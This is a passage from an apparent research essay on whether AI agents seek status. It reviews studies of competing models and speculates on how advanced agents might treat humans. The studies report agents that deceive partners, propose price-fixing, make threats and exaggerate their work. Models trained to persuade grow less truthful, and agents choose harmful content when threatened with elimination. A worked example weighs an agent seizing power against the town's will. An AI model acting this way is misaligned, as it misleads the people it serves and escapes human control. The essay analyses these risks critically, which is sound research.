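Even when the tables are read correctly, the models' choices have other possible explanations. The prompt presented the game as a 100-point evaluation and included whether each model was ahead or behind. A model might reasonably infer that its task was to beat the other player, and try to win as a chess program does. The models also had nothing to lose, because the points couldn't be exchanged for anything.

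The peer's moves weren't real either. The researchers told the model what the peer had chosen, so the model had no actual rival to deter or relationship to protect. The experiment can show how a model reacts to a description of an aggressive rival, but not how it would treat a rival it had to keep working with.

A dislike of being behind can lead to the same choices as a wish to be ahead. Suppose a model subtracts 0.6 for every point by which it trails and adds nothing for leading. Option A in the first table is then worth 5 − 1.2 = 3.8 and B is worth 4, so the model picks B. It would never choose C or D, because it is already ahead at B. The choices of Claude and DeepSeek fit this motive as well as they fit a moderate β. Only Llama's clearly don't fit it, and Llama also scored high for reducing its peer's points in the "constant" table, where going beyond B brings no extra lead. That looks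 more like spite or confusion than a steady wish for rank.

Ramamoorthy and colleagues also gave models four questionnaires about envy, adapted from ones psychologists use on people. On one of them, average ratings ran from 4.73 to 6.73 out of 7, which would indicate a lot of envy if taken at face value. Gemini 2.0 Flash called it "infuriating" that a lesser model had surpassed it. But the items were leading. For one, Gemini had to rate how strongly it agreed that it was "hard to bear" when GPT-5-mini was more intelligent. A model trained on a great deal of human writing can predict how an envious character would reply.

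The answers weren't consistent either. Gemini gave the most hostile answers on that questionnaire and the most modest ones on another, where models compared themselves with an imaginary sibling. The paper acknowledges that models may report emotions they don't have. Its points game is better evidence than its questionnaires, because a choice at least means giving something up in the game.

### When only one agent can win

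In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) studied how agents behave when they have an obvious reason to want first place. Four leading models of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4, discussed a question over several rounds. In the competitive version, the researchers told the agents that the discussion was a zero-sum game with one winner and that the loser would be "removed from the platform". They also told each agent that its first priority was to complete the task.

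Another AI model rated the agents' contributions for flattery, alarmist language, exaggerated claims about their own work and attacks on others. The table compares these "over-competition" scores in ordinary debates and in debates with one winner. The last column shows the agents' accuracy, measured by the share of correct answers for factual questions and by a fact-checking score for the other two tasks.

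| Task | Over-competition | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 0.07 → 0.19 | 0.24 → 0.20 |
| Open research questions | 0.25 → 1.15 | 0.28 → 0.10 |
| Persuasive essays | 0.27 → 1.18 | 0.50 → 0.26 |

The agents mostly boasted. They competed much harder on tasks without a right answer, where boasting is more likely to work. Groups of ten behaved much like groups of four, which makes sense because an agent that exaggerates its own work gains on all its rivals, however many there are.

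The result reflects the instructions as much as the agents. The same models hardly competed in ordinary debates. They tried to win when the prompt told them they had to win to survive, but an agent that cared only about finishing its job would do the same if it expected losing to get it removed before it could finish. It is just as unclear whether agents care about rank in any other contest they are told to win, including business simulations such as Vending-Bench Arena.

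Still, the agents' answers became less accurate, even though their instructions put the task first. If the agents knew they were trading accuracy for a better chance of winning, this was a sacrifice for rank, though an instrumental one. But they may not have known, since a writer can exaggerate without noticing that the answer has become less accurate. The study also didn't offer them an explicit choice between a better answer and a better chance of winning.

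Changing the rules of the debate also changed how the agents behaved. When Ma and colleagues added a judge that commented fairly on the quality of each proposal, the over-competition score for persuasive essays fell from 1.18 to 0.71. But on factual questions the judge halved accuracy, from 0.20 to 0.10, perhaps because it discouraged the agents from trying unlikely answers. A judge that openly favoured some agents produced more flattery. These results are fairly good news for the town in the laboratory example, because whoever runs the public board could change how the agents compete without changing what they want.

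Afterwards, the researchers told each agent in turn that it had won and that it had lost, and asked for its reaction. Agents told they had lost accepted their removal at least 98% of the time. When told it had won, Claude Opus 4 gave up the victory in 19% of cases. An agent that wanted first place for its own sake would probably give way less often, but these were only verbal responses, and models have learned how people express good sportsmanship.

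### What about newer models?

The models in these experiments are much less capable than the best models of late 2026. A limited search found related recent work but no later study that offered current models a higher rank in exchange for giving something up, though such a study may exist.

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) gave agents a choice between acting on their own and making a query that helped the group. In some cases the query lowered the agent's own payoff, which the agent had been told to maximise. Anthropic's Fable and Opus models understood the payoffs perfectly, yet Fable made the query in 97.9% of these cases and Opus in 46.3%. The paper suggests that the models were putting safety first.

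Sacrificing your own payoff for the group is roughly the opposite of seeking status. But no agent in this task could sacrifice its own payoff to bring a rival down, and a model can be generous to a group while still seeking to be its most admired member. These models' odd choices did not come from misreading the payoffs, unlike those of the DeepSeek model that confused −3 with −4.

A suitable test already exists for people. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) describes the Social Value Orientation measure, in which a person makes six choices about how to divide points with someone else. The results give an angle:

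angle = arctan((average for other − 50) / (average for self − 50))

Someone who takes an average of 80 points and leaves the other person 40 has an angle of arctan(−10/30), or about −18°. An angle below −12.04° counts as competitive, because the person has passed up points to leave the other with less. An angle between −12.04° and 22.45° counts as individualist, meaning the person mostly ignores what the other gets. An agent's angle would be a more standard measure than payoff tables made up for one study, but it would still not distinguish a wish to be ahead from spite.

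A single measurement wouldn't be enough to show that a model cares about rank. The formula gives the same result if every payoff is multiplied by ten, so the thresholds in the first *neuralFOMO* table would still be 0.2, 2 and 3. But *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that five commercial models changed how often they cooperated when only the scale of the payoffs changed. A model might therefore appear to have a β of 1 when playing for 5 points and 0 when playing for 50. It would have to make similar choices at different scales, with no mention of an evaluation, and when the points were worth something to it, before anyone could conclude that it cares about rank.

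## How do competing AI agents treat weaker agents and the people they serve?

Businesses increasingly use AI agents to deal with one another's agents, and these agents can compete whether or not they care about rank. Their behavior when they compete gives some idea of how more capable agents might treat weaker agents and people. The studies so far cover AI agents and human audiences, many of them simulated, but not animals.

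### A year of selling snacks

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test. It studied Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which usually four agents each run a vending-machine business at the same location on a San Francisco street for a simulated year. They compete for the same customers and can send one another money, goods and private emails. Each starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee and goes out of business after ten consecutive days without paying. The agents were told to run a profitable business, and their instructions neither encouraged nor forbade deception or collusion.

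Over 20 simulated years, 13 models sent 2,583 emails. Another AI model judged the emails, and software checked their factual claims against the simulation's records. Li and colleagues call 12.6% of the emails misaligned, meaning they contained a false claim, manipulation, a proposal to collude or a threat. Misaligned emails appeared in every simulated year, and 59 of the 79 businesses sent at least one. With two other models as judges, the rates were 11.5% and 10.4%.

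The 12.6% includes false claims that may have been unintentional. About two thirds of the misaligned emails made false factual claims, mostly about past payments or deliveries. The main judge reviewed the available summaries of the agents' reasoning, which covered 131 of these emails, and found no confirmed intent to deceive in any of them. Excluding the audited false claims lowers the rate to 7.5%. However, the summaries may omit some of the reasoning, and the reasoning behind 69 emails that looked harmless showed knowing misrepresentation. The agents could also have checked every false payment claim against their bank records. A trading partner that relies on a false record can lose money whether or not the sender meant to deceive it.

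### Did stronger agents pick on weaker ones?

To measure capability, Li and colleagues ranked 12 of the models by the profit each made running a vending business without competitors. They then tested whether an email was more likely to be misaligned when the sender ranked further above the recipient.

There was no sign that stronger models singled out weaker ones. The odds ratio for the capability gap was 1.04, where 1 means no effect and 2 would raise a 10% chance to about 18%. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Stronger models didn't send more misaligned emails overall either.

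But a larger gap in ability could have doubled the odds of a misaligned email without the study detecting it. The p-value of 0.91 implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 2 for the odds ratio. With the two replacement judges, the intervals ran from 0.40 to 1.60 and from 0.58 to 2.52.

The definition of misalignment could also have hidden some exploitation. If many of the false claims were honest mistakes, they would have reached strong and weak partners alike, making any tendency to target weak partners harder to detect. Selling stock to another agent at any price counted as ordinary business unless the email also involved something like deception or pressure, so a strong agent could have overcharged a weak one without sending a misaligned email. The models were also all recent ones from leading developers, so the gaps in ability between them were probably much smaller than the gap between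 a very advanced agent and a person.

The 12 models made an average profit of $3,076 when they worked alone and $1,447 when they competed. The largest drops were among the leading models, and three models made slightly more than they had alone. Judging roughly by profits, the stronger models don't seem to have gained at the expense of the weaker ones, although the weaker models had earned less alone and so had less to lose.

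### Scarcity and retaliation

An agent's circumstances predicted its behaviour better than its ability did. When its stock was in the lowest quarter for that simulated year, the odds of a misaligned email were 1.58 times as high (95% interval 1.09 to 2.29), which would raise a 10% chance to about 15%. This result is somewhat fragile, because the ratio fell to 1.36 and 1.31 with the replacement judges, and neither is clearly different from 1. In an exploratory breakdown, low stock was not associated with more false claims, but the odds of manipulation were 8.6 times as high, though with a wide interval of 2.6 to 39.

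Agents were also more likely to send a misaligned reply if their partner had recently sent them a misaligned email. The odds were 1.65 times as high (1.25 to 2.18) when at least one of the partner's last five emails was misaligned. The ratio was still 1.42 when Li and colleagues compared each agent only with itself, which they did because agents that behave badly with everyone could explain part of the effect.

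These are correlations, and an agent that is short of stock differs from others in many ways. If the effects are causal, a laboratory agent that was short of electricity might be more dangerous to its neighbours than one that was merely cleverer than them, and a single manipulative agent could make the other four behave worse. Over the year, the odds of an email being misaligned fell by about 10% every 30 days, but we can't tell why from the data.

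### What happened to the customers?

The customers stood to lose when the agents stopped competing. About a fifth of the misaligned emails proposed or hinted at collusion, such as fixing retail prices. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 told Gemini 3 Pro that several sellers had been discussing prices of $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, and asked if it would join them. The agents were the only sellers at the location, so customers would have had no cheaper machine to use.

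Seeking status might have helped these customers, as it did in Ireland's model of competing firms. Suppose two sellers each make 10 if they keep to an agreed price, but a seller that undercuts the other makes 9 and leaves its rival with 5. A seller that cares only about profit keeps the agreement. A status-seeker with a rank weight of β = 1 also adds its lead over its rival to its profit, so keeping the agreement is worth 10 to it and breaking it is worth 9 + (9 − 5) = 13, and it cuts its price.

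### Obeying a superior

Rank could also put others at risk if low-ranking agents do whatever high-ranking ones ask. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) had six language models play pairs of characters such as a school principal and a teacher, or a head chef and a sous-chef. In one experiment, a character made a request that a model ought to refuse, and an AI judge decided whether the other character complied.

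In all six models, low-status agents complied with harmful requests more often than high-status agents did, by 2.0 to 3.7 percentage points. Depending on the model, low-status agents complied with 7.4% to 11.5% of the requests and high-status agents with 5.2% to 8.1%.

The direction of the difference is more reliable than the exact rates. For one model, Qwen 2.5 7B, the main results give 11.5% for subordinates and 8.1% for superiors, but a comparison of model sizes in the same paper gives 7.3% and 5.5%. The requests also varied in seriousness, and one example is a request for a dirty joke.

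The gap was generally smaller in larger models, and instructions could almost remove it. When Vijjini and colleagues described the effect to GPT-5 and asked the model to avoid it, GPT-5 complied with no more than 0.3% of the requests, whoever made them.

Even a small gap could matter if many agents showed it. Barkett, who found that a senior label made the stronger of two models more stubborn, points out that developers could give such roles to millions of agents at once. If the top-ranked laboratory agent asked the others to do something that would harm the town, slightly more of them might agree than if a low-ranked agent had asked. But the models in this experiment were playing human characters who weren't competing for anything. The experiment shows how agents respond to assigned rank, but it doesn't show how they treat those they have beaten.

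### Keeping agents out of the centre

Agents can also harm weaker ones just by ignoring them. In Zhang and Krishnamurthy's networks, each agent receiving a message decided how much text, further discussion and reasoning effort to devote to the sender. A type of agent had a lot of influence if the others took in more from it than it took in from them.

When the agents differed only in their underlying model, those with the stronger model usually had more influence. For example, GPT-4.1 tended to outrank GPT-4.1-mini, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama tended to outrank the 8-billion-parameter one. The weaker agents ended up at the edge of the network, and this did not require hostility from the others.

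Zhang and Krishnamurthy use the term "glass ceiling" differently, for agents that stay at the edge even though they are at least as capable as those at the centre. They produced this by giving the agents different jobs. In the question-answering task, some agents explained answers and others verified them. The explainers generally gained more influence when every agent ran on the same model, and they usually kept this advantage when the verifiers ran on a stronger one. In debates, agents that argued for a position also gained more influence than those that argued against it.

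This might be a bigger problem for the town than the exclusion of weak agents. If the laboratories had a few agents whose job was to check the others' safety claims, those agents could have little influence because of their instructions, even if they were very capable.

Zhang and Krishnamurthy also tried to reduce the imbalance by giving less weight to messages from explainers to verifiers, which improved accuracy modestly. But when the more influential agents were also the more reliable ones, the same kind of change made the results worse. So the people who rely on a network may benefit when it ignores weak agents, even though the weak agents and their owners don't.

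### Winning over an audience

In many contests an audience chooses the winner, so a contestant can gain by misleading the audience instead of attacking its rival. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people chose between them. Training then made the model more likely to write like the winning version. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each version.

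The table shows the results for text feedback. The gain is how many percentage points above 50% the trained model's win rate against the untrained one was. The last column shows how often a separate AI model found misrepresentation (in sales) or disinformation (in the other two tasks), before and after training.

| Task | Model | Gain | Deceptive texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | +0.5 | 0.91% → 1.27% |
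| Sales | Llama | +5.9 | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | +3.0 | 5.70% → 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | +4.9 | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | +7.5 | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | +2.4 | 7.78% → 5.53% |

Deception increased in five of the six cases, although the models had instructions in their prompts to stay truthful. In one pitch, the trained model described a watch case as soft silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. Populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour also increased in both models.

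El and Zou's summary makes the trade-off sound more dramatic. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% boost in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. Only the last pair comes from a single training run. The run that gained 6.3 points in sales had 5.7% more deceptive marketing. In the elections task, the 4.9-point gain came from Llama and the 22.3% rise in disinformation came from Qwen, which gained only 2.4 points. The deception figures are also percentage increases from low starting rates, so 188.6% more disinformation means about three more false posts in every hundred.

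Deception and success didn't always rise together, either. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by about 40% while its sales hardly changed, and Llama gained on social media while its disinformation fell. Some of the increase in deception may be a side effect of further training rather than something that won over the audience. Researchers could test this by training a model on randomly chosen pitches and checking whether it also becomes less truthful.

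The gains carried over to real people in the one case El and Zou tested. Participants compared product descriptions by the trained and untrained versions of Llama, and chose the trained version's in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. This doesn't show that participants preferred the false descriptions, because the vast majority of the trained model's descriptions contained no misrepresentation. But a company could use simulated customers to train a model that sells better to real ones, and it might not notice a small rise in false claims.

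In this contest, as in most training by comparison, the model could not sabotage its rival, but it could still mislead the customers. So preventing agents from harming each other doesn't protect the people who judge them.

### Does a leaderboard make agents more harmful?

Li and colleagues' agents had instructions to make a profit, and El and Zou's models learned to win approval. An agent with no interest in rank would have had the same reasons to collude or exaggerate. These studies show how competition can affect others, but they don't test the effects of a wish for status. Neither study let agents improve their rank by giving up something else they were trying to get, as the points game in *neuralFOMO* did.

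*MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque et al., 2026) comes somewhat closer, because it compares agents working alone with agents that could see a live leaderboard. In each round, an agent read about a news event, chose a meme and decided which online community to post it to. It earned points, called karma, for popular posts. Some of the memes were harmful, such as those that mocked a disability or contained slurs. The prompt warned that offensive memes had a 30% chance of being removed, which carried a penalty.

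Across ten models, agents chose harmful memes an average of 43% of the time when working alone with a modest target and 46% of the time in a tournament with the leaderboard. Six models chose them more often in the tournament, including Gemma3-27B (72% to 92%), and four less often, including GPT-5.1 (39% to 22%). The small average rise suggests that seeing their rank didn't make agents in general much more willing to cause harm, although the tournament also differed in reducing the earnings of agents that picked the same meme or community.

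Agents with less karma made harmful choices about as often as those with more, though a strong desire to catch up might have led them to take more risks. Sakib and colleagues report harmful choices in 37.2% of cases above the median karma and 37.8% of cases below it, but neither figure fits well with the 46% average from the final standings.

The threat of elimination had a clearer effect. When agents worked alone, started below their target and could be eliminated for falling too low, the average rose to 58%, and all ten models chose harmful memes more often than under the modest target. Sakib and colleagues then tested each part of this pressure separately on three of the models. A higher target, threatening language and an instruction to maximise karma aggressively made no clear difference on their own. Adding an elimination rule in calm language raised harmful choices from 29.6% to 38.8%,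 an increase of 9.2 points (95% interval 1 to 17). The agents may have been trying to stay in the contest rather than to rank highly in it, as may also have been the case in Ma and colleagues' debates, where losing meant removal from the platform.

These rates overstate how much serious harm the agents chose. Sakib and colleagues reviewed 380 of the picks counted as harmful by hand and judged 152 to be genuinely harmful and 228 to be merely edgy.

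In every event, the best harmful meme also had a lower expected return than the best harmless one, on average about half as much. The three agents with the fewest harmful picks took the top three places. But this depended on the rules Sakib and colleagues chose. If harmful memes had brought higher returns, the agents that were least careful about harm would have had the advantage.

The agents didn't seem to learn much from punishment. They chose harmful memes 63.3% of the time in the round after a removal, compared with 34.5% after a round without one. Part of the difference is because the models that chose the most harmful memes also tended to have the most posts removed. But if each model had kept to its average rate, the gap would have been only about 5 points instead of 29, judging by the final standings. Taking away an agent's winnings after it harms someone may therefore protect people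 less than making the harmful choice impossible.

An agent can cause harm even when it has no stake of its own. In a further test, instead of competing for themselves, three models advised a client on which meme to post. Harmful choices rose by 9 points on average, mostly because of Gemini 3 Flash. The models mentioned the risks more often but still recommended the harmful memes.

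## What could humans be to agents that compete for status?

The competing agents in Vending-Bench Arena cared about the simulated customers because those customers had money to spend. Much more advanced agents competing with each other for rank might want other things from people, or might not want anything from them.

Agents that compete for status could treat people as rivals to beat, an audience to impress, possessions to show off, instruments to win with, or bystanders to ignore. In the laboratory example, human researchers who entered the public board would be rivals. If the townspeople voted on the rankings, they would be an audience. An agent that boasted about how clever it had made its townspeople would treat them as possessions, and two agents that backed opposing candidates for mayor would use the candidates as instruments. If the agents dealt only with one another, the townspeople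 would be bystanders. One person could have several of these roles at once.

### Rivals

Barnett argues in *We probably won’t just play status games with each other after AGI* that AIs will join human status contests as peers. The essay responds to a common prediction that once machines meet everyone's material needs, people will mostly compete with other people for status. Barnett expects AIs to have excellent memories, courage and a good sense of humour, and expects people to accept them as friends, romantic partners and competitors. Barnett thinks that most people who discovered their closest friend had been a robot all along would be confused but would still care about the friend.

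This argument is mainly about whether people would accept AIs. Humans would be rivals only if the agents also wanted to beat them, and an agent can be a good friend without wanting that. The essay's other main argument gives a reason to doubt that they would. Barnett predicts that people will upgrade their minds or copy them onto computers, and that these enhanced people would find it strange to compete for status with ordinary humans, whose abilities would be far below their own. Advanced AIs would presumably find it just as strange.

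One commenter on the essay objected that the contest would be like toddlers playing basketball against NBA stars, because the two sides could share a court but wouldn't really be competing. Another pointed out that people admire winners for doing something impressive within the rules. The chess computer Deep Blue did not gain high status by winning, and athletes who take drugs lose status. Sports already separate competitors by sex and weight, so people would probably bar AIs from their status contests too. Even without a ban, everyone would expect the AI to win, so they wouldn't be impressed when it did.

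These objections are strong when admiration is the only prize, but weaker when the winner also gets a job, a partner or an audience. A songwriter who loses her listeners to an AI has lost them whether or not anyone admires the AI. Bans would also be hard to enforce against an AI that could pass for a person, as the robot friend did.

How the agents would treat human rivals depends on whether they care about their rank or the size of their lead. Suppose the five laboratory agents score between 90 and 100 on the board and the human team scores 5. An agent that cares only about its rank gains nothing by harming the team, which is too far behind to threaten it, but it would have reason to harm a team that scored 95. An agent that cares about the size of its lead would benefit from lowering even a distant rival's score, and a very capable agent might be able to do a lot of damage while losing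 little itself.

Humans are at risk as rivals only if agents compare themselves with humans, and much more capable agents may not, just as adults don't usually take pride in outrunning toddlers. The risk is therefore greatest while agents are only slightly ahead of humans, or in the few contests where humans can keep up.

### An audience the agents don't respect

An agent that has nothing to prove by beating humans might still want their admiration. A passage in the *Phenomenology of Spirit*, by the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel, suggests that this admiration would disappoint it. In it, two people fight to the death because each wants the other to recognise him as free. If one dies, the survivor has nobody left to recognise him. If one surrenders, he becomes the slave and the winner becomes his master. The master is then recognised, but only by someone he treats as an inferior, and Hegel calls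 this recognition "one-sided and unequal".

*Introduction To the Reading of Alexandre Kojève* describes how Kojève, a later interpreter of Hegel, developed this point. Kojève calls mastery "an existential impasse". The master enjoys not having to work, but this pleasure doesn't truly satisfy him, because he risked his life for recognition and got it from someone he uses as a thing.

If this is right, an agent that could make the whole town bow to it would not value the bow. One might hope that the agent would then treat people as equals, because only free people could give it the recognition it wanted. *What’s Wrong with the Master?* (2025) gives several reasons to doubt that Hegel's argument can do so much:

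- The master may not want recognition. The paper quotes Frantz Fanon, who wrote about race and colonialism, as saying that the master he has in mind laughs at the slave's consciousness and wants only work.
- Masters can recognise one another. The philosopher Allen Wood points out that members of a privileged caste can respect each other as persons, treat everyone else as nonpersons, and have nothing to lose by it.
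- The master may not mind depending on the slave, which Hegel's interpreters treat as the other flaw in mastery. In a weak sense, anyone who throws litter into a garden depends on the gardener. The master also relies on the slave's work, but he may be perfectly happy with that arrangement.

Wood's point is the most damaging here, because agents that compete for status have peers by definition. Five agents that respect one another don't need the town's respect, and if they have machines to do their work, they don't need its labour either. *What's Wrong with the Master?* concludes that mastery is wrong mainly because the master dominates someone, not because he fails to get what he wants. An agent's wish for recognition would not stop it from dominating humans, so it would have to care that domination is wrong in itself.

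An agent that doesn't value human esteem has no reason to force people to praise it, which is one consolation for the town.

### When human judges would still count

Human esteem could matter a great deal if it brought the agents something else. Suppose the town decides each year which laboratory gets an extra 100 units of power. Each agent has a one-in-five chance of winning and spends 5 units on its campaign, so it expects to gain 20 − 5 = 15. It could instead take the power without permission. If this works, which has a chance p, the agent gains 100. If it fails, the town and the other laboratories cut the agent off, and it loses 50. The agent therefore expects

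100p − 50(1 − p) = 150p − 50

from theft, which is more than 15 if p is above about 0.43. The agent has a reason to seek the town's approval only as long as theft is more likely to fail than that.

The town's legal rights affect this calculation only if they lower p or increase what the agent would lose. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) similarly argues that a formal right to override the decisions of a superintelligent AI in government is not enough if people lack the practical ability to use it. Independent central banks are acceptable partly because legislators can change a bank's mandate, and occasionally do. People would need to keep the same kind of control over an agent that, by assumption, is far more capable than they are.

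Competition between the agents might help the town keep it. If one laboratory stole the power, the other four would fall behind, so they would have a reason to enforce the town's decision. But this protection would disappear if all five agreed to take the power and share it.

Agents would have a reason to please judges like these, but what pleases people doesn't always serve them. The models that El and Zou trained to win over simulated audiences usually became slightly less truthful, and townspeople judging research they couldn't follow would be easier to fool than shoppers. The best safeguard might be the agents' rivals, who would gain by exposing a false claim unless they were making the same one.

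People could also be useful as judges, even if they controlled no resources. Each laboratory agent has a reason to talk down its rivals' work, but the townspeople don't care who wins. They could judge without being able to do the work themselves, just as diners who can't cook still decide which restaurants are famous. However, the agents would probably find an automatic test, or a weaker AI with no stake in the result, more accurate than a human jury.

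Fame among humans could also become a status symbol by convention, as the colour green did among Cross and colleagues' simulated agents. Each agent would then want human followers because other agents respected those who had them. *What's Wrong with the Master?* quotes the philosopher Robert Brandom, who compares Hegel's master to someone who wants to be a celebrity and comes to feel contempt for the masses. An agent could similarly want a million human admirers without caring about the opinion or welfare of any one of them.

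### Possessions and instruments

In *Playing Games Across the Superintelligence Divide*, Isaksen, Togelius and colleagues (2016) catalogued games that superintelligent AIs might play with people. They assumed there would be more than one such AI, and reasoned by analogy from the games that adults play with children, experts with novices, and humans with animals. They sorted the games into friendly games, learning games, observational games, and domination games, in which the weaker player suffers or has no choice about taking part. The table gives some examples. Isaksen and colleagues wrote about play, not status, so the roles in the last column are an interpretation.

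| Game today | Version with AIs as the stronger players | Role of humans |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching a dog tricks | AIs compete over how advanced the skills are that they can teach humans | Possession |
| Dog shows | AIs compete to breed and train humans to set criteria | Possession |
| Dog races | AIs gamble on contests between humans | Instrument |
| Handicaps in Go and golf | Humans join an AI's team to make an uneven match fair | Instrument |
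| Polo | Humans and AIs play in mixed teams | Instrument |
| Games that use live bacteria | AIs use humans as game pieces | Instrument |

Isaksen and colleagues suggest several reasons why such AIs might play. Their designers might build in a wish to play, or an AI that began as a copy of a human brain might keep the brain's playfulness. An AI that wanted to learn quickly might look for tasks it had only partly mastered, and a safe task of that kind is much like a game. Agents might also play to impress one another, which, unlike the other reasons, involves rank.

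A human is most clearly a possession when an AI boasts, in the paper's words, "Look what my human can do!" The AI would have a reason to keep the person healthy and teach them well, perhaps better than any human school could. It might also want its peers to see how generous it was. But the person's value to it would depend on how they compared with other agents' humans. If the agents judged their humans by mathematical ability, an owner would have little use for a person of average talent and a reason to hold back a rival's best student. Breeding is even more disturbing, because the owner would choose people's traits to suit the agents judging them.

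People could become status possessions only if agents had enough control to train or breed them and other agents were impressed. Training a brilliant human would show an agent's skill only if less able agents couldn't do it. Agents that could test one another directly would not need such proof, but they might still keep people as trophies if it were fashionable.

Agents might use humans as instruments, valuing them for what they do in the contest. Isaksen and colleagues imagine a game of alliances and negotiation between 100 people, each advised by an AI. The AIs might play better without the humans, but human charm, loyalty and deceit would make the result less certain and the game more dramatic. If two laboratory agents advised opposing candidates for mayor, both candidates might welcome the help. But each agent would care whether its candidate won, not whether the town was well run afterwards,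 and it might prolong a local quarrel because it was a good test of skill.

An agent would use people in this way only if it needed them for something. It might need their unpredictability, but the law seems a more likely reason, at least at first. If only a human can be mayor or own a laboratory, an agent that wants to win an election or control a company needs a human to act for it. That would give the person some bargaining power, which a game piece doesn't have. Isaksen and colleagues describe a case in which AIs use people as pieces but don't dispose of them after each game, and call even this only "slightly more positive".

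### Would a kind owner be good enough?

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, said in 1970 that if people were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that this would be disastrous however kind the owner was. Sparrow uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, in which one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in choices that the other is in a position to make. Power is arbitrary when nothing forces its holder to respect the interests of the people it affects, as they themselves see them. An owner who never uses this power still dominates the pet, because even a dog that has the run of the house has it only as long as its owner allows.

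Sparrow considers three ways in which a powerful AI might avoid dominating people, and rejects them all:

- The AI might interfere only when it was in people's interests. But a benevolent dictator is still a dictator.
- It might ask people what they wanted and then carry it out. But citizens can ultimately overthrow a government that stops listening to them, and they could not overthrow a superintelligence.
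- Its designers might guarantee that it would never want to harm people. But it could still harm them if it did want to. People would be free only if the AI were incapable of wanting to, and Sparrow doubts that anyone could build such a limit into a superintelligence, or that a machine with such a limit would be a genuine agent.

Pettit also proposes an "eyeball test", which people pass if they can look each other in the eye without fear or deference. Sparrow expects humans to fail this test with a superintelligence and to work at pleasing it, as dogs and cats do with their owners. Sparrow thinks a real risk of creating such an AI would be a strong reason to stop the research that could lead to it.

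Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that the same argument would show that nobody should want God to exist. God could interfere in anyone's choices, and people could not control God or remove God from power. Anyone who would welcome a perfectly good God must therefore reject one of Sparrow's premises. Luck suggests rejecting the premise that we should want to be completely free.

Luck also describes a future in which luxury has corrupted humanity, and people decide to attack alien civilisations before they become a threat. An AI that could stop them would be better than one that could never act against human interests. Parents also dominate their children, and removing that power would deprive the children of things that matter more, such as good care and intimacy. Luck uses this comparison only to show that domination is sometimes acceptable, not to claim that adults are like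 children. We should want as much freedom as possible while still allowing interference when it is right.

The comparison with God won't persuade people who are content to wish that God didn't exist, but the example of the aliens shows that freedom from domination isn't all that matters. Still, Luck's defence covers only an agent that interferes for the right reasons, and Luck isn't especially confident that a friendly AI would do so. An owner that competes for status by training its people to outshine a rival's is interfering for the wrong reason. It may treat them well, but only as long as good treatment impresses its peers.

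Having several owners might make people safer without making them free. One agent might protect the town from another to weaken its rival. On Pettit's account, the agents would still dominate the townspeople, who would control none of them. The usual remedies for domination, such as replacing officials or limiting their mandates, would not help much. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* points out that these remedies work on institutions, whereas here the problem would be the gap in ability. But people protected by a balance of power would probably be much better off than people with one unchecked owner, even if neither group was free in Sparrow's sense.

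### Beings made to be inferior

An agent could create weaker AI systems just to rank above them, but its rivals would have no reason to count them. Suppose the agent in fourth place out of five on the laboratories' board adds five weak AI systems to it. The agent is now fourth out of ten, so it has moved from the bottom half to the top half without improving, but the same three agents are still ahead of it.

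Hegel's problem is even worse for an agent that makes its own admirers. If an admirer would praise its maker whatever the maker did, its praise is no evidence that the maker deserves it. People often enjoy a chatbot's flattery anyway, and an advanced agent might enjoy such praise too if its training had taught it to want signs of deference rather than respect itself.

Creating such beings might also wrong them. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) discusses whether it can be right to create willing servants, such as Sun Probe, an imaginary AI that is wholeheartedly devoted to its mission and the sacrifice it requires. Sun Probe endorses its own treatment, so it is not obvious that anyone has wronged it. But the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue that if the mission were trivial enough, Sun Probe's devotion would show a lack of self-respect, so creating it would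 be wrong. The paper adds that the makers of willing servants may give them no chance to reflect on and change their values.

Both objections apply strongly to a being made only to rank below its maker, because it is hard to think of a more trivial purpose. The maker could avoid both objections by creating admirers that it was sure had no experiences or interests. But an agent that wanted real recognition would probably value recognition from such admirers least.

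Humans could be better off if agents could create perfectly devoted admirers whenever they liked, because the agents would have less reason to force people into that role.

### Bystanders

The agents might be so absorbed in one another that they hardly noticed people. There is a reasonable case that this would be safe. People ignore most species, including nearly all plankton. Even when an animal is a nuisance, as jellyfish are to swimmers, avoiding it is usually easier than wiping it out. Greater ability would make it easier for AI agents to get rid of humans, but also to avoid them. Status-seeking agents would have a further reason to leave people alone, because fighting such weak opponents would take effort and win them no respect.

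But people have also destroyed many rainforest species without giving them any thought. Indifferent agents might, without setting out to, harm people who were in their way or who needed the same electricity.

*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) models another way powerful agents could leave humans out, by trading only with one another. In the model, each agent spends fixed shares of its money on its own products and on other agents' products, and cares only about its average benefit in the very long run. An agent recovers money it spends on others' products only when other agents buy from it, so buying the best products isn't always wise.

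Suppose agent A gets a benefit of 1 from each dollar it spends on its own products and b from each dollar it spends on B's, while B spends all its money on A. If A spends a share p of its money on B, it ends up holding 1/(1 + p) of all the money, and its benefit in each round is

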